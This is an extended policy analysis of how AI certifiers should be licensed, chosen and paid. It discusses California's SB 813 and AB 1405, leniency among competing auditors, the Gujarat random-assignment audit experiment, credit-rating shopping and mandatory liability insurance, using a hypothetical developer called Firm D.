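Fathom, which promotes independent oversight of AI, proposes a version in between. Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his paper. In Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a state government sets safety outcomes after hearing from the public, and licenses independent verification organizations (IVOs). The IVOs turn the outcomes into technical criteria and check the models of developers who volunteer. A model that passes earns a "gold standard" seal, and the state can choose to add legal protection as a further incentive. A model loses the seal if it no longer meets the criteria, and IVOs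 that are no longer independent of industry lose their licences.

Fathom expects a "race to the top", in which safer products win more customers. This could happen among developers if buyers trust the seal. It is less likely among the IVOs, because the single gold seal doesn't show which IVO awarded it. A hospital that sees the same seal on two models will not pay extra for the one certified by the stricter IVO, so Firm D will not pay extra to be certified by a stricter IVO.

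### Competing on leniency

The main objection to competing certifiers is that a developer who fails one assessment can try another certifier, and a certifier who fails too many developers runs out of customers. This can weaken standards even if nobody takes a bribe. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

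The usual reply is that the government can revoke a lenient certifier's licence. Whether this works depends on how much the certifier gains by being lenient, how much the licence is worth, and how likely the government is to revoke it.

Suppose a certifier does ten assessments a year at $1 million each and makes a profit of $100,000 on each. Its licence is worth about five years of profits, or $5 million. If it relaxes its standards, four more developers will hire it each year, adding $400,000 to its annual profit. Relaxing its standards is then profitable unless the chance of losing the licence is above 8% a year.

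A government that waits for a disaster to expose lenient certifiers probably won't reach the 8% annual chance of exposure needed to offset the profit from leniency. If the chance that a serious accident exposes a certifier is 2% a year, leniency costs the certifier an average of $100,000 a year and earns it $400,000.

The government could instead repeat some of the assessments. Suppose the lenient certifier has wrongly passed two of its 14 clients, and each year a public agency repeats one assessment chosen at random. The agency then has a 14% chance of finding a wrong result, which is enough to make leniency unprofitable. If a repeat costs as much as the original assessment, this adds about $71,000, or 7%, to each client's bill, which seems reasonable.

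The agency must also be willing to act on what it finds. If it revokes the licence only half the time, the certifier's risk of losing it falls to 7% and leniency becomes profitable again. The agency may hesitate when there are only three or four competent certifiers, because closing one leaves its clients without an assessor and puts its past certificates in doubt. The certifier will also argue that it and the agency simply disagreed, and on a question like whether a test was realistic, it may be right. Narrow claims, such as that two fingerprints match, leave less room for this kind of dispute, so they make licensing easier as well as certification.

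A legislature that offers liability protection could also end it for every client of a certifier that loses its licence. Firm D would then have a reason to avoid the most lenient certifier on the market.

### What California enacted

California is the first American state to regulate who may audit AI systems, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary credential for independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405 requires certain auditors to register.

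SB 813 was much closer to Ball's proposal at first. BillTrack50's *CA SB813* records that, in the version introduced in February 2025, the state's Attorney General would have designated private regulators for renewable three-year terms. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, certification might have protected developers in civil lawsuits. By January 2026, the bill included a new state commission. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's source. An analysis for the California Assembly describes a later draft in which the commission would write both minimum and advanced safety standards, and IVOs would be "effectively super-auditors".

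The bill lost most of these provisions before it passed. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), includes no commission and no legal shield. The state's Government Operations Agency writes the criteria for designating IVOs, and these must cover expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies being assessed. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. The agency does not have to set any safety outcome for IVOs to achieve, and no developer has to hire an IVO.

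California has therefore adopted the licensed private bodies but neither of the proposed ways to bring them customers. Clark and Hadfield would have required developers to buy the bodies' services, and Ball would have rewarded developers that did. SB 813's only inducement is a provision on lawsuits over harm from an AI system, which makes an audit performed to a standard identified under the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The law firm on Mondaq thinks courts may treat such an audit as a mitigating factor, but calls the exact meaning unclear. The provision does not require an IVO to have done the audit.

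The agency must have procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation. These must take into account failure to follow appropriate standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. The list does not include bad results as such, though repeatedly approving dangerous models could count as conduct of that last kind. SB 813 also does not require the agency to repeat any IVO's work. Each IVO will send the agency an annual report describing its own methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

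AB 1405, in the text given by CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), is less selective about who may register but has stricter rules for how auditors behave. An auditor registers by paying a fee and supplying contact details, qualifications, a description of its services and its operating procedure. It does not have to pass an examination. Once registered, it may not audit its own work or assign someone who had a material role in the matter under audit during the previous 12 months. It must keep its records for ten years, and it may not punish employees who report misconduct.

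An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The weaker final text bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit.

The rule on reports may be the most useful part of AB 1405 for process certificates. An auditor must describe the limits of the audit, including anything within its scope that it did not assess and any material gaps in the evidence or access it received. This is close to what Firm D's certificate ought to include in its column on what each claim leaves out. However, the auditor has to give the report only to the developer, and the law does not entitle the hospital to see it.

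It is also unclear how much of this would apply to Firm D's certifier. AB 1405 covers audits of controls, processes or systems that are "necessary for compliance with state law". If claim 2 helped Firm D to meet a California privacy law, checking it might be covered. Checking claim 4, on whether graders saw the model's reasoning, probably would not be covered unless some law required that practice. A company could therefore sell Firm D a certificate for claim 4 without registering. SB 813 is similarly unclear, since it directs the agency to consider an IVO's abilities with respect to a system or model "in operation". Read literally, that phrase concerns deployed systems more than how developers train them, though it may just be loose drafting.

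### Which dates are right

Secondary accounts disagree about these laws. An August article called SB 813 a failed bill, which was at best premature. GovBuddy's record shows that the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments by 37 votes to 0 on 30 August and that Newsom signed the bill ten days later. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) also reported the signing. GovBuddy's summary of the bill is out of date, because it still describes the abandoned commission.

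Early drafts of AB 1405 set a deadline of 1 January 2027 for the auditor registry. The enacted law moved it to 1 January 2029 and made it illegal from the same day for an unregistered person to offer, sell or conduct a covered audit. Newsom then brought the registry forward to 1 December 2027 in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which he signed on 18 September 2026. The summary on Mondaq gives the registry deadline as 1 December 2027 in one place and 1 May 2027 in another. The December date is correct, because the order's May deadline is for the IVO criteria.

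The order does not change the date when the ban on unregistered auditors takes effect. For just over a year, auditors will be able to register, but unregistered ones will still be able to work.

| Measure | Who must undergo assessment | Who approves assessors | Legal effect | Main dates | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Government Operations Agency designates IVOs | An audit to an identified standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit | IVO criteria due 1 January 2028, brought forward to 1 May 2027 | Signed 9 September 2026 |
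| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Government Operations Agency registers auditors | Bans unregistered auditors from covered audits | Registry due 1 January 2029, brought forward to 1 December 2027; ban starts 1 January 2029 | Signed 9 September 2026 |
| Executive Order N-9-26 | Nobody | No change | Directs state agencies; gives nobody enforceable rights | Recommendations due 16 November 2026 | Signed 18 September 2026 |
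| California's *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* | Major developers, throughout development | The state would license IVOs | None unless the legislature acts | Published 16 November 2026 | Recommendations |
| White House accord | Nobody by law; six companies volunteered | No licensing body reported | None | 29 September 2026 | Signed |

### California's next proposal

In the executive order, Newsom also asked for advice on whether the state should go further, for example by requiring large developers to accept IVOs working inside their laboratories, or by having IVOs verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments that developers already file with the state.

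*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the Government Operations Agency wrote with advice from Hadfield and three other outside experts, resembles her idea of regulatory markets much more closely than SB 813 does. The state would set baseline standards, and developers would have to undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports.

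Verification during training would matter most for process certificates. A developer could no longer satisfy its assessor with the finished model alone, so someone would have to examine the logs. The requirement for unredacted findings would also help, since Firm D could not hide a bad report.

It is unclear whether Firm D, a small company that sells to hospitals, would have to take part. The governor's announcement refers to standards for "all AI companies", but UA.News describes duties for major developers of advanced models.

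The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or technical expertise, CalMatters reports. These grounds are sensible, but an independent, expert IVO can still be lenient, and somebody would have to repeat its work to find out. The report proposes a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a public computing service, though a small part could pay for repeat assessments. The report also raises the possibility that officials, not developers, would assign the auditors.

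None of this is binding. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December.

Six days before the report appeared, a group convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published a more cautious one, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). It concerns SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which lets large developers design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to check their claims. Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. They also warn that governments may entrench policies that don't work if they act early, and may leave people exposed to serious risks if they act late.

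That warning applies to licensing. If California sets its IVO criteria in May 2027, it will probably do so before anyone has measured how much auditors agree, but SB 813 requires the agency to review the criteria regularly. A cautious agency could begin with short licences and narrow claims, then demand more as it learned which assessors did good work.

### One licence or fifty

The software industry objects that each state might have its own standards and its own approved assessors. Industry associations, including TechCA, opposed AB 1405 when it came before a state Senate committee, according to the California Senate's *AB 1405*. Singer and colleagues report that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes states continuing to pass AI laws while the Trump administration tries to remove rules it considers burdensome.

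The objection has some force for a company like Firm D. If five states each required a separate $1 million assessment by their own certifier, Firm D would spend $5 million on certificates. The certificate was worth at most $2 million on one sale, so Firm D would need at least three such sales to recover the $5 million. For a large developer, this would be a minor expense.

To reduce the duplication, SB 813 requires the agency, where practicable, to align its criteria with existing audit standards and accept reports prepared for similar requirements. The law firm on Mondaq cautions that this is not automatic and that a company with an ISO 42001 or SOC 2 audit would still have to find and fill the gaps.

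Fathom proposes that states recognise one another's approvals, as they do with driving licences. This would solve the cost problem, but it could revive the leniency problem among the states. If every state must accept a certificate from an IVO licensed anywhere, developers will look for the least demanding IVO in the least demanding state, and that state might welcome the business. Recognition would be safer if the states first agreed on minimum standards and let one another check their IVOs' work.

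A federal licence would avoid this, but the White House has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is not legally enforceable. Firm D has not signed it, and its hospital customers would still have to judge an auditor for themselves.

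## Deciding who chooses and pays the certifier

Under most proposals, a licensed certifier's customer would be the company it judges. Firm D would choose a licensed certifier, negotiate the fee and pay it. This arrangement, called developer-pays, is convenient because the developer has the money, the logs and a reason to want the certificate. But a certifier that denies Firm D a certificate will probably lose it as a client.

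Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, list company accounts, credit ratings, food safety, ISO 14001 and carbon offsets among the other markets where the audited firm chooses and pays its auditor. They knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed those auditors' incentives. After the energy company Enron collapsed, the United States created a body to oversee auditors. Three former heads of the financial regulator also wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

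Brundage and colleagues note that Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. An honest audit could have cost Andersen both sources of income. Andersen also had to audit work it had helped design.

An evaluator that takes no fee can still be in a weak position, because it needs the developer's permission to test the next model. The METR employee who described "soft pressure" to California senators said it arises because auditors want AI companies to keep working with them, CalMatters reports. Brundage and colleagues think evaluators may soften their conclusions for the same reason. Philanthropy pays for some of today's AI assessments, but this removes only part of the conflict, because the evaluators still need access to the models.

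### What it costs to be honest

Suppose that Firm D's future custom is worth $8 million to its certifier, counting yearly certificates for several models and some consulting. The certifier discovers that claim 2 is false, because Firm D also trained on a dataset of patient records that is not on its list. If the certifier refuses to sign, it loses the $8 million. If it signs, it keeps the custom, and there is a 5% chance that somebody exposes the false certificate. Honesty pays only if

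5% × penalty > $8 million,

which means a penalty above $160 million. The penalty includes everything that exposure would cost the certifier, such as fines, damages and the loss of other clients.

A big accounting firm might have $160 million to lose, but most of the specialists who can read training logs work for small nonprofits. A certifier with $10 million in assets cannot lose more than that, even if the legal penalty is higher. Honesty would then be more profitable than dishonesty only if the chance of exposure were above 80%.

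Now suppose an outside body assigns the certifier to Firm D at a fixed fee, and will assign next year's certifier without asking Firm D. The certifier no longer loses future certification work by refusing to sign. It might still hope for consulting work from Firm D, worth perhaps $500,000.

| Custom at stake | Chance of exposure | Penalty needed for honesty to pay |
|---|---|---|
| $8 million | 5% | $160 million |
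| $8 million | 20% | $40 million |
| $500,000 | 5% | $10 million |
| $500,000 | 20% | $2.5 million |
| Nothing | Any | None |

If the outside body also bans consulting for companies the certifier assesses, the amount at stake and the penalty both fall close to zero. This looks much easier than fining a small nonprofit $160 million.

Most auditors care about more than money, which the calculation leaves out, and few people would knowingly sign a false certificate. But many decisions are close, and research that Duflo and colleagues cite suggests that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

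### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested a reform of this kind with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor, who visited three times a year to measure emissions. The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no audit firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification for filing a false report.

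Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly. At that price, some auditors probably didn't take all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use for enforcement and barely looked at them.

The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked 233 plants at random for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system ran for two years, 2009 and 2010, and made four changes:

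- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- **Payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, which covered the cost of the work and left a small profit.
- **Repeat measurements.** Staff from independent engineering colleges returned to the plants and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the percentage but not which readings it would include.
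- **Bonuses.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the engineering colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare what auditors reported with what came out of the chimneys and pipes.

| | Old system | New system |
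|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Plants that auditors reported as just under the limit for particulates (soot and dust) | 73% | 39% |
| Plants that were just under it, according to the repeat readings | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, when the true figure was 59%. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported readings just under the limit for too many plants.

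Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of the 34 in the second year), and they reported more pollution at plants in the new system than at plants that had hired them directly. Better auditors alone therefore don't seem to explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the drop in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the cuts, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The estimate depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it by almost half.

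The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator closed plants, cut off their utilities or threatened closure in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where a plant was only slightly over. Accurate reports therefore put mainly the worst polluters at risk of these penalties.

The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but there was no randomised comparison. The researchers argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. Without assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract customers. And if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements, a randomly assigned auditor will not make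 them.

They estimate a cost of $1,300 per plant and a benefit of $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years if, for example, the people repeating the measurements began to collude with the auditors. The regulator was convinced and adopted random assignment and double-checking across the state on 23 January 2015, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study.

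### What carries over to AI

In *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, its summary of the experiment, J-PAL considers it reasonable to assume that suitably adapted reforms would have similar results in other audit markets. Duflo and colleagues, however, caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. The conflict of interest is the same in AI, but only part of the remedy transfers easily.

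Random assignment transfers fairly well to AI, although there are fewer certifiers to draw from. Gujarat had about 40 audit firms, while perhaps four organisations could check Firm D's claim about its graders. Each of the four would expect to draw Firm D two or three times in a decade, which is acceptable as long as Firm D has no influence over the draw. If only one of them has the right skills, the problem is greater because there is no choice to randomise. An AI certifier also needs months to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than one year for complicated clients, and a three-year term without immediate renewal would probably suit Firm D.

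Repeat measurements are harder to apply to AI. The engineering colleges in Gujarat used the same instruments at the same outlets as the auditors, so a large difference was good evidence that something had gone wrong. AI has no comparable instrument for matters of judgement, such as whether a safety test was realistic. But a second team can compare the fingerprints for claim 5, recompute some of the training jobs, or re-examine the episodes the certifier sampled for claim 4.

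There are also too few assessments to grade certifiers the way Gujarat graded its auditors. Suppose a certifier does ten assessments a year and gets 10% of them wrong on average. If an outside body repeats two, it has an 81% chance of finding nothing wrong, so a bonus based on the result would mostly reward luck. The outside body would learn more by rechecking 200 small findings spread across all ten assessments, because a 10% error rate would produce about 20 mistakes.

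The plants in Gujarat also had a reason to fear an accurate report. Nearly 10% of them had temporarily lost their utilities in the year before the experiment. Nobody can cut off Firm D's electricity for failing a voluntary assessment, so Firm D might keep an honest certifier's unfavorable report to itself.

The low price of audits in Gujarat was a sign that auditors were skipping the work, and a buyer can easily check AI audits for the same sign. An AAL-2 audit should cost $1 million or more. If Firm D paid $100,000 for one, the hospital should ask what the certifier left out.

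### Rewarding certifiers for looking

If a government pays certifiers a bounty for each false claim they catch, they have a reason to check only while cheating is fairly common. Suppose the bounty is $2 million and a thorough check costs $300,000. A check is then worth making only if there is more than a 15% chance that the developer is cheating. Once cheating becomes rarer than that, certifiers stop checking, and developers can start cheating again.

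*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in training language models. In its simplest model, one AI answers questions and another decides whether to check the answers. At equilibrium, a heavier penalty for bad answers leads to less checking, and the share of bad answers stays the same. The same logic could apply to certifiers, so a government that raised fines but let its inspectors decide how often to check might gain very little. Gujarat avoided this by fixing the share of repeat measurements at 20%.

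*Both eyes open* (2023), Bova and others' model of regulatory markets for AI, favours "vigilant incentives", which pay private regulators by default but withhold the money if they miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught. This gives a certifier a reason to keep looking even when it rarely finds anything. But someone has to discover what the certifier missed, and if cheating is rare there will be little to discover.

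Planted errors could help with this. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) in which the employer secretly changes something at random and checks whether the inspector reports it. With the agreement of one or two people at Firm D, the outside body could add a fake training run on patient records to the logs that the certifier receives. The outside body would not need an agreed way of measuring, because it would already know the right answer. A certifier that reported 9 out of 10 planted errors would deserve its fee. This would catch a certifier that doesn't read the logs, though it would not test the certifier's judgement about safety tests.

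### What a single certifier would reveal

Having only one certifier would stop developers from playing certifiers off against one another, but that certifier might disclose little of what it learns. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that, under certain conditions, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether a product meets some minimum standard, and can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

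Suppose, for example, that AI models are worth between $0 and $10 million to a hospital, with values spread evenly across that range. Developers know the value of their own models, but hospitals do not. One certifier can measure the value exactly.

If the certifier publishes each model's exact value, its most profitable fee is $2.5 million. Only developers with models worth more than $5 million will pay it, so the certifier earns an average of $1.25 million for each developer in the market. If it instead gives the same certificate to everyone who clears a trivial standard, the certificate tells hospitals almost nothing, and a certified model is worth $5 million on average. If hospitals also assume that any uncertified model is worthless, every developer will pay up to $5 million for a certificate, and the certifier earns four times as much as it would by publishing exact values.

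The example assumes that hospitals expect the worst of uncertified models and that the quality of each model is fixed. But careful development costs money, and no developer would pay for it if every model got the same certificate. *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries* analyses this case and finds that a monopoly certifier provides some information, but through noisy signals.

Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, find that a certifier's interests also limit what buyers learn, because the design that maximises its profit leaves some sellers uninformed about their own quality. A seller with a bad result can then keep quiet and look like one that was never tested.

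Existing labels fit the general pattern. *Coarse Grades* compares two American labels for household products. Energy Star is voluntary and shows only that a product meets a standard for low energy use. EnergyGuide is compulsory for large appliances and gives their exact energy use and expected cost. Private certifiers that issue pass-or-fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratory, typically keep the exact test results confidential.

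So a government that licenses a single AI certifier should also decide what the certifier must publish. For Firm D's certificate, this would include the assurance level, the exclusions and the percentage of training episodes behind claim 4. Lizzeri finds that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure without such a rule. But competition also has a drawback when developers choose the certifier.

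### Shopping among credit raters

Companies that issue bonds usually pay a credit rating agency to judge how likely they are to repay. An issuer that can approach several agencies may publish only the best rating, which can mislead investors even if every agency is honest. Suppose Firm D is below the standard, and each certifier has a 20% chance of passing it by mistake. If Firm D tries three certifiers and their mistakes are independent, it has a 49% chance of getting at least one pass.

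Rating agencies may also favour the client. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of this. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams at one agency that rated collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with new business, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business to lose.

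Neither result directly shows an issuer shopping for ratings, and other differences between the two agencies might explain part of the second result. But we would expect the second result if an agency adjusted its ratings to keep valuable clients, and it matches the reasoning behind the $160 million penalty.

In 2008, New York's attorney general persuaded the rating agencies to require payment up front, presumably so that an agency would still get paid for a rating the issuer disliked. A similar rule for AI would make certifiers' pay depend less on giving a pass. Firm D could still hide its failures, so certifiers should also have to disclose every application they receive. The hospital could then see that two other certifiers had turned Firm D down.

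### Who else could pay

In a short appendix, Brundage and colleagues list alternatives: payment by insurers, pools run by regulators, levies on the industry, payment by business customers in high-stakes sectors, or some mixture of these. They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention but recommend none of the options because there is little evidence about how well each works. Two of the paper's many contributors work at the AI Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the insurance option.

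| Arrangement | Who chooses the certifier | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-pays | Developer | Developer | The certifier needs to please the developer |
| State assignment | Officials, or a random draw | Developer or a public pool | Officials may choose badly or for political reasons |
| Industry levy | Whoever runs the fund | All developers | Large developers may control the fund |
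| Payment by customers | Customers | Customers | Each waits for another to pay |
| Mandatory insurance | Insurer | Developer, through its premium | Insurers lack data and cannot cover catastrophes |

**State assignment** is the closest option to the Gujarat system, and CalMatters reports that California's expert panel advised the state to consider it. Legislators who take this up should remember that Gujarat also fixed the fee and had some of the work repeated. If Firm D could still negotiate the fee with its assigned certifier, it could press for a cheaper and quicker assessment. If nobody repeated any of the work, the certifier could do as little as it liked, since Firm D could not dismiss it.

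Officials might also prefer a certifier that shares their politics or one that never embarrasses them. A random draw from a list of qualified certifiers would limit the effect of these preferences. Firm D could be allowed to reject one name, in case the draw produces a competitor's business partner.

**An industry levy** would spread the cost of audits across developers. A levy of 0.1% on $50 billion of revenue would raise $50 million a year, enough for about 50 AAL-2 audits at $1 million each. If Firm D had revenue of $40 million, it would pay $40,000, a small fraction of what its own audit would cost. The levy has to be compulsory, because careless developers would not volunteer. A levy also doesn't settle who spends the money. If the largest developers contribute most of the fund and sit on its board, they could favour the certifiers they find easiest to deal with.

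**Payment by customers** gives the certifier a client that wants the truth. But customers can easily share an audit's findings, so each would rather read another's copy than pay. Suppose 20 hospitals would each gain $100,000 from knowing whether Firm D's claims are true. A $1 million audit would be worth $2 million to them together, but no single hospital would pay for it. A purchasing group could collect $50,000 from each. It would still need Firm D's permission to see the logs, which Firm D might refuse unless the group buys a lot of its products.

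### Mandatory insurance

The most ambitious alternative is to make developers buy liability insurance and have the insurers hire the certifiers. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, by the Institute for Law and AI in AI Frontiers, argues for this approach. It objects that under the leading proposals for licensing certifiers, developers would typically choose and pay their own. An insurer, by contrast, has its own capital at risk if a developer it covers is careless.

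Suppose an insurer covers Firm D for up to $50 million. It believes that a careful developer has a 0.5% chance each year of causing a claim for the full amount, and a careless one has a 2% chance. The expected annual cost is $250,000 for a careful developer and $1 million for a careless one, so finding out which kind Firm D is would be worth up to $750,000 to the insurer in the first year. The insurer might therefore buy an AAL-1 audit, which costs $300,000 to $600,000, but it would hesitate over AAL-2 unless the results stayed useful for several years. Insurers would probably hire honest certifiers and ask them for fairly shallow work.

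Insurers can also pay for safety measures that benefit more than one client. The Institute for Law & AI compares this to fire insurance. A fire-resistant house protects the neighbours too, so its owner has too little reason to invest, but an insurer that covers most of the street gains from every fire it prevents. An insurer with ten AI developers as clients might similarly pay for a tool that detects when graders can see a model's reasoning.

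AIUC-1, the standard for AI agents, is already linked to insurance through its owner. A standard-setter that also bore the cost of claims would lose money by being lenient. But the accredited firms that carry out the audits have the usual reasons to please the client unless they share in the losses.

Insurance helps buyers tell good developers from bad ones only if the insurer inspects them. Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, makes this point with a theoretical model of professional firms, such as radiology practices, that promise to pay damages if their AI-assisted work is wrong. The promise is informative because a careless firm expects to pay out more often. But if an insurer covers the damages and charges every firm the same premium, the promise costs a careless firm no more than a careful one.

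In Bauer's model, the part of the promise that separates good firms from bad ones has a limit. Ignoring the insurer's mark-up, the limit is the firm's own capital plus a share of the insurer's capital equal to the chance that an audit reveals whether the firm is good or bad. If the firm puts up $2 million and an insurer that never audits puts up $20 million, the limit is $2 million. If audits succeed half the time, it is $12 million. A hospital should therefore ask whether Firm D's insurer inspected anything, and not be too impressed by the size of the policy.

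#### Too little data

Insurers normally set premiums from past claims, and AI has few. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* identifies missing data on the frequency and size of losses as the problem to fix first, and proposes a federal database of AI incidents modelled on one in aviation. If insurers had covered 200 developers for a year without a claim, the true annual claim rate could still be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence. The fair premium for a $50 million policy could then be anything up to $750,000, so the data would do little to help insurers price Firm D's policy.

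Dean Ball, who proposed the voluntary licensing scheme, made the same objection in replies to readers on his blog, Hyperdimensional. He wrote that no insurer really wanted to enter the market because nobody could model the risks, and that a government cannot will a market into existence. This now looks slightly too pessimistic, since Bauer reports that policies specifically for AI liability appeared in 2025 and 2026, with limits in the tens of millions of dollars. But Ball was right about a good part of the industry, as insurers also began adding exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies in January 2026.

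One of Ball's readers replied that certifiers would have the same problem because they would also face unknown risks. This is true of a certifier that promises a safe model, but one that checks whether Firm D used 14 listed datasets does not need to know any probabilities. Insurers could use such certificates to fill the gap in their data. If developers with process certificates made fewer claims, insurers would have a reason to charge them less, and hospitals would have some evidence that the certified practices work.

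#### Losses too large to insure

Even with better data, insurers would have too little reason to prevent catastrophes, because policy limits cap their losses. Suppose a $1 million precaution reduces the annual chance of a $10 billion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. The precaution saves society an average of $10 million a year. An insurer whose policy stops at $50 million saves only $50,000, so it will not insist on the precaution or pay a certifier to check it. The insurer would break even with a limit of $1 billion, at least ten times the limits Bauer describes. Many customers also use the same model, so one fault could produce hundreds of claims at once.

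The developer's own liability does not solve this problem, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Ball points out that a catastrophe would ruin every AI company except the biggest technology firms, and that companies in other industries tend to ignore risks of that size.

Developers could insure one another. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) discusses making AI companies share liability for one another's catastrophic failures, which might lead them to set up mutual insurance funds like those of large American law firms. Each member would then have a reason to want the others inspected. If five developers shared losses equally, a $1 billion accident at one would cost each of the other four $200 million, so they would probably want a strict certifier. But the developer responsible would pay only $200 million too, so it would have less reason to be careful. Each member would also have to let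 an inspector chosen by its competitors read its training logs.

Only the government could cover losses too large for any mutual fund. CSIS suggests that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses, similar to the Price-Anderson system for American nuclear accidents. A free backstop would make matters worse, because neither developers nor their insurers would pay for the largest risks that developers create. The government could charge each developer according to its risk, but it would then need somebody to examine the developer's training and testing. With taxpayers' money at stake, it would have good reason to choose the certifier itself, as an insurer would.

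## Giving buyers and developers a reason to want certificates

Certification only works if someone wants the certificate, regardless of who pays the certifier. Firm D will not give outsiders six months of access to its training logs unless customers pay more for a certified model or refuse to buy an uncertified one. Some large buyers started asking for AI certificates in 2025 and 2026, but in the clearest examples the certificates cover a company's management or policies, not how it trained a particular model.

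### Who is asking

The hospital has good reason to want evidence about training, because thorough testing is expensive. In April 2026 the blog Data Leverage estimated the cost of having doctors check a medical model in 30 specialties, with 1,000 cases in each, ten reviews of every case and half an hour per review. The total was 150,000 hours, or $30 million at $200 an hour, for one version of the model. The hospital planned to pay only $10 million for the model. Evidence about training could be a cheaper substitute if it predicts how well the model works, and the blog assumes it does in at least some important fields.

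**Business customers** can refuse to deal with uncertified suppliers, as Microsoft does. Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2025) required an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from suppliers whose AI systems had "sensitive uses", such as medical diagnosis, credit scoring and university admissions. Microsoft's purchasing software checks a supplier's status before allowing a contract, and a supplier that misses a 90-day deadline risks losing its place in the payment system. A new edition followed in March 2026, and its requirements for independent assurance cover both companies that build AI systems and companies that use somebody else's, according to SC&H's *Microsoft DPR Version 12 Updates*. A company that builds a hospital assistant on Firm D's model would therefore have a reason to ask Firm D for evidence.

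However, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is company-wide, so Firm D's careless competitor could also qualify. Microsoft holds the certificate for its Copilot assistant, and Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports that the auditor found no failures and suggested no improvements for the second year running. A-LIGN's *Why ISO 42001 Is About to Become Table Stakes* predicts that customers will routinely expect the certificate within two years. A-LIGN has an interest in that prediction, but concedes that the market hasn't fully caught up.

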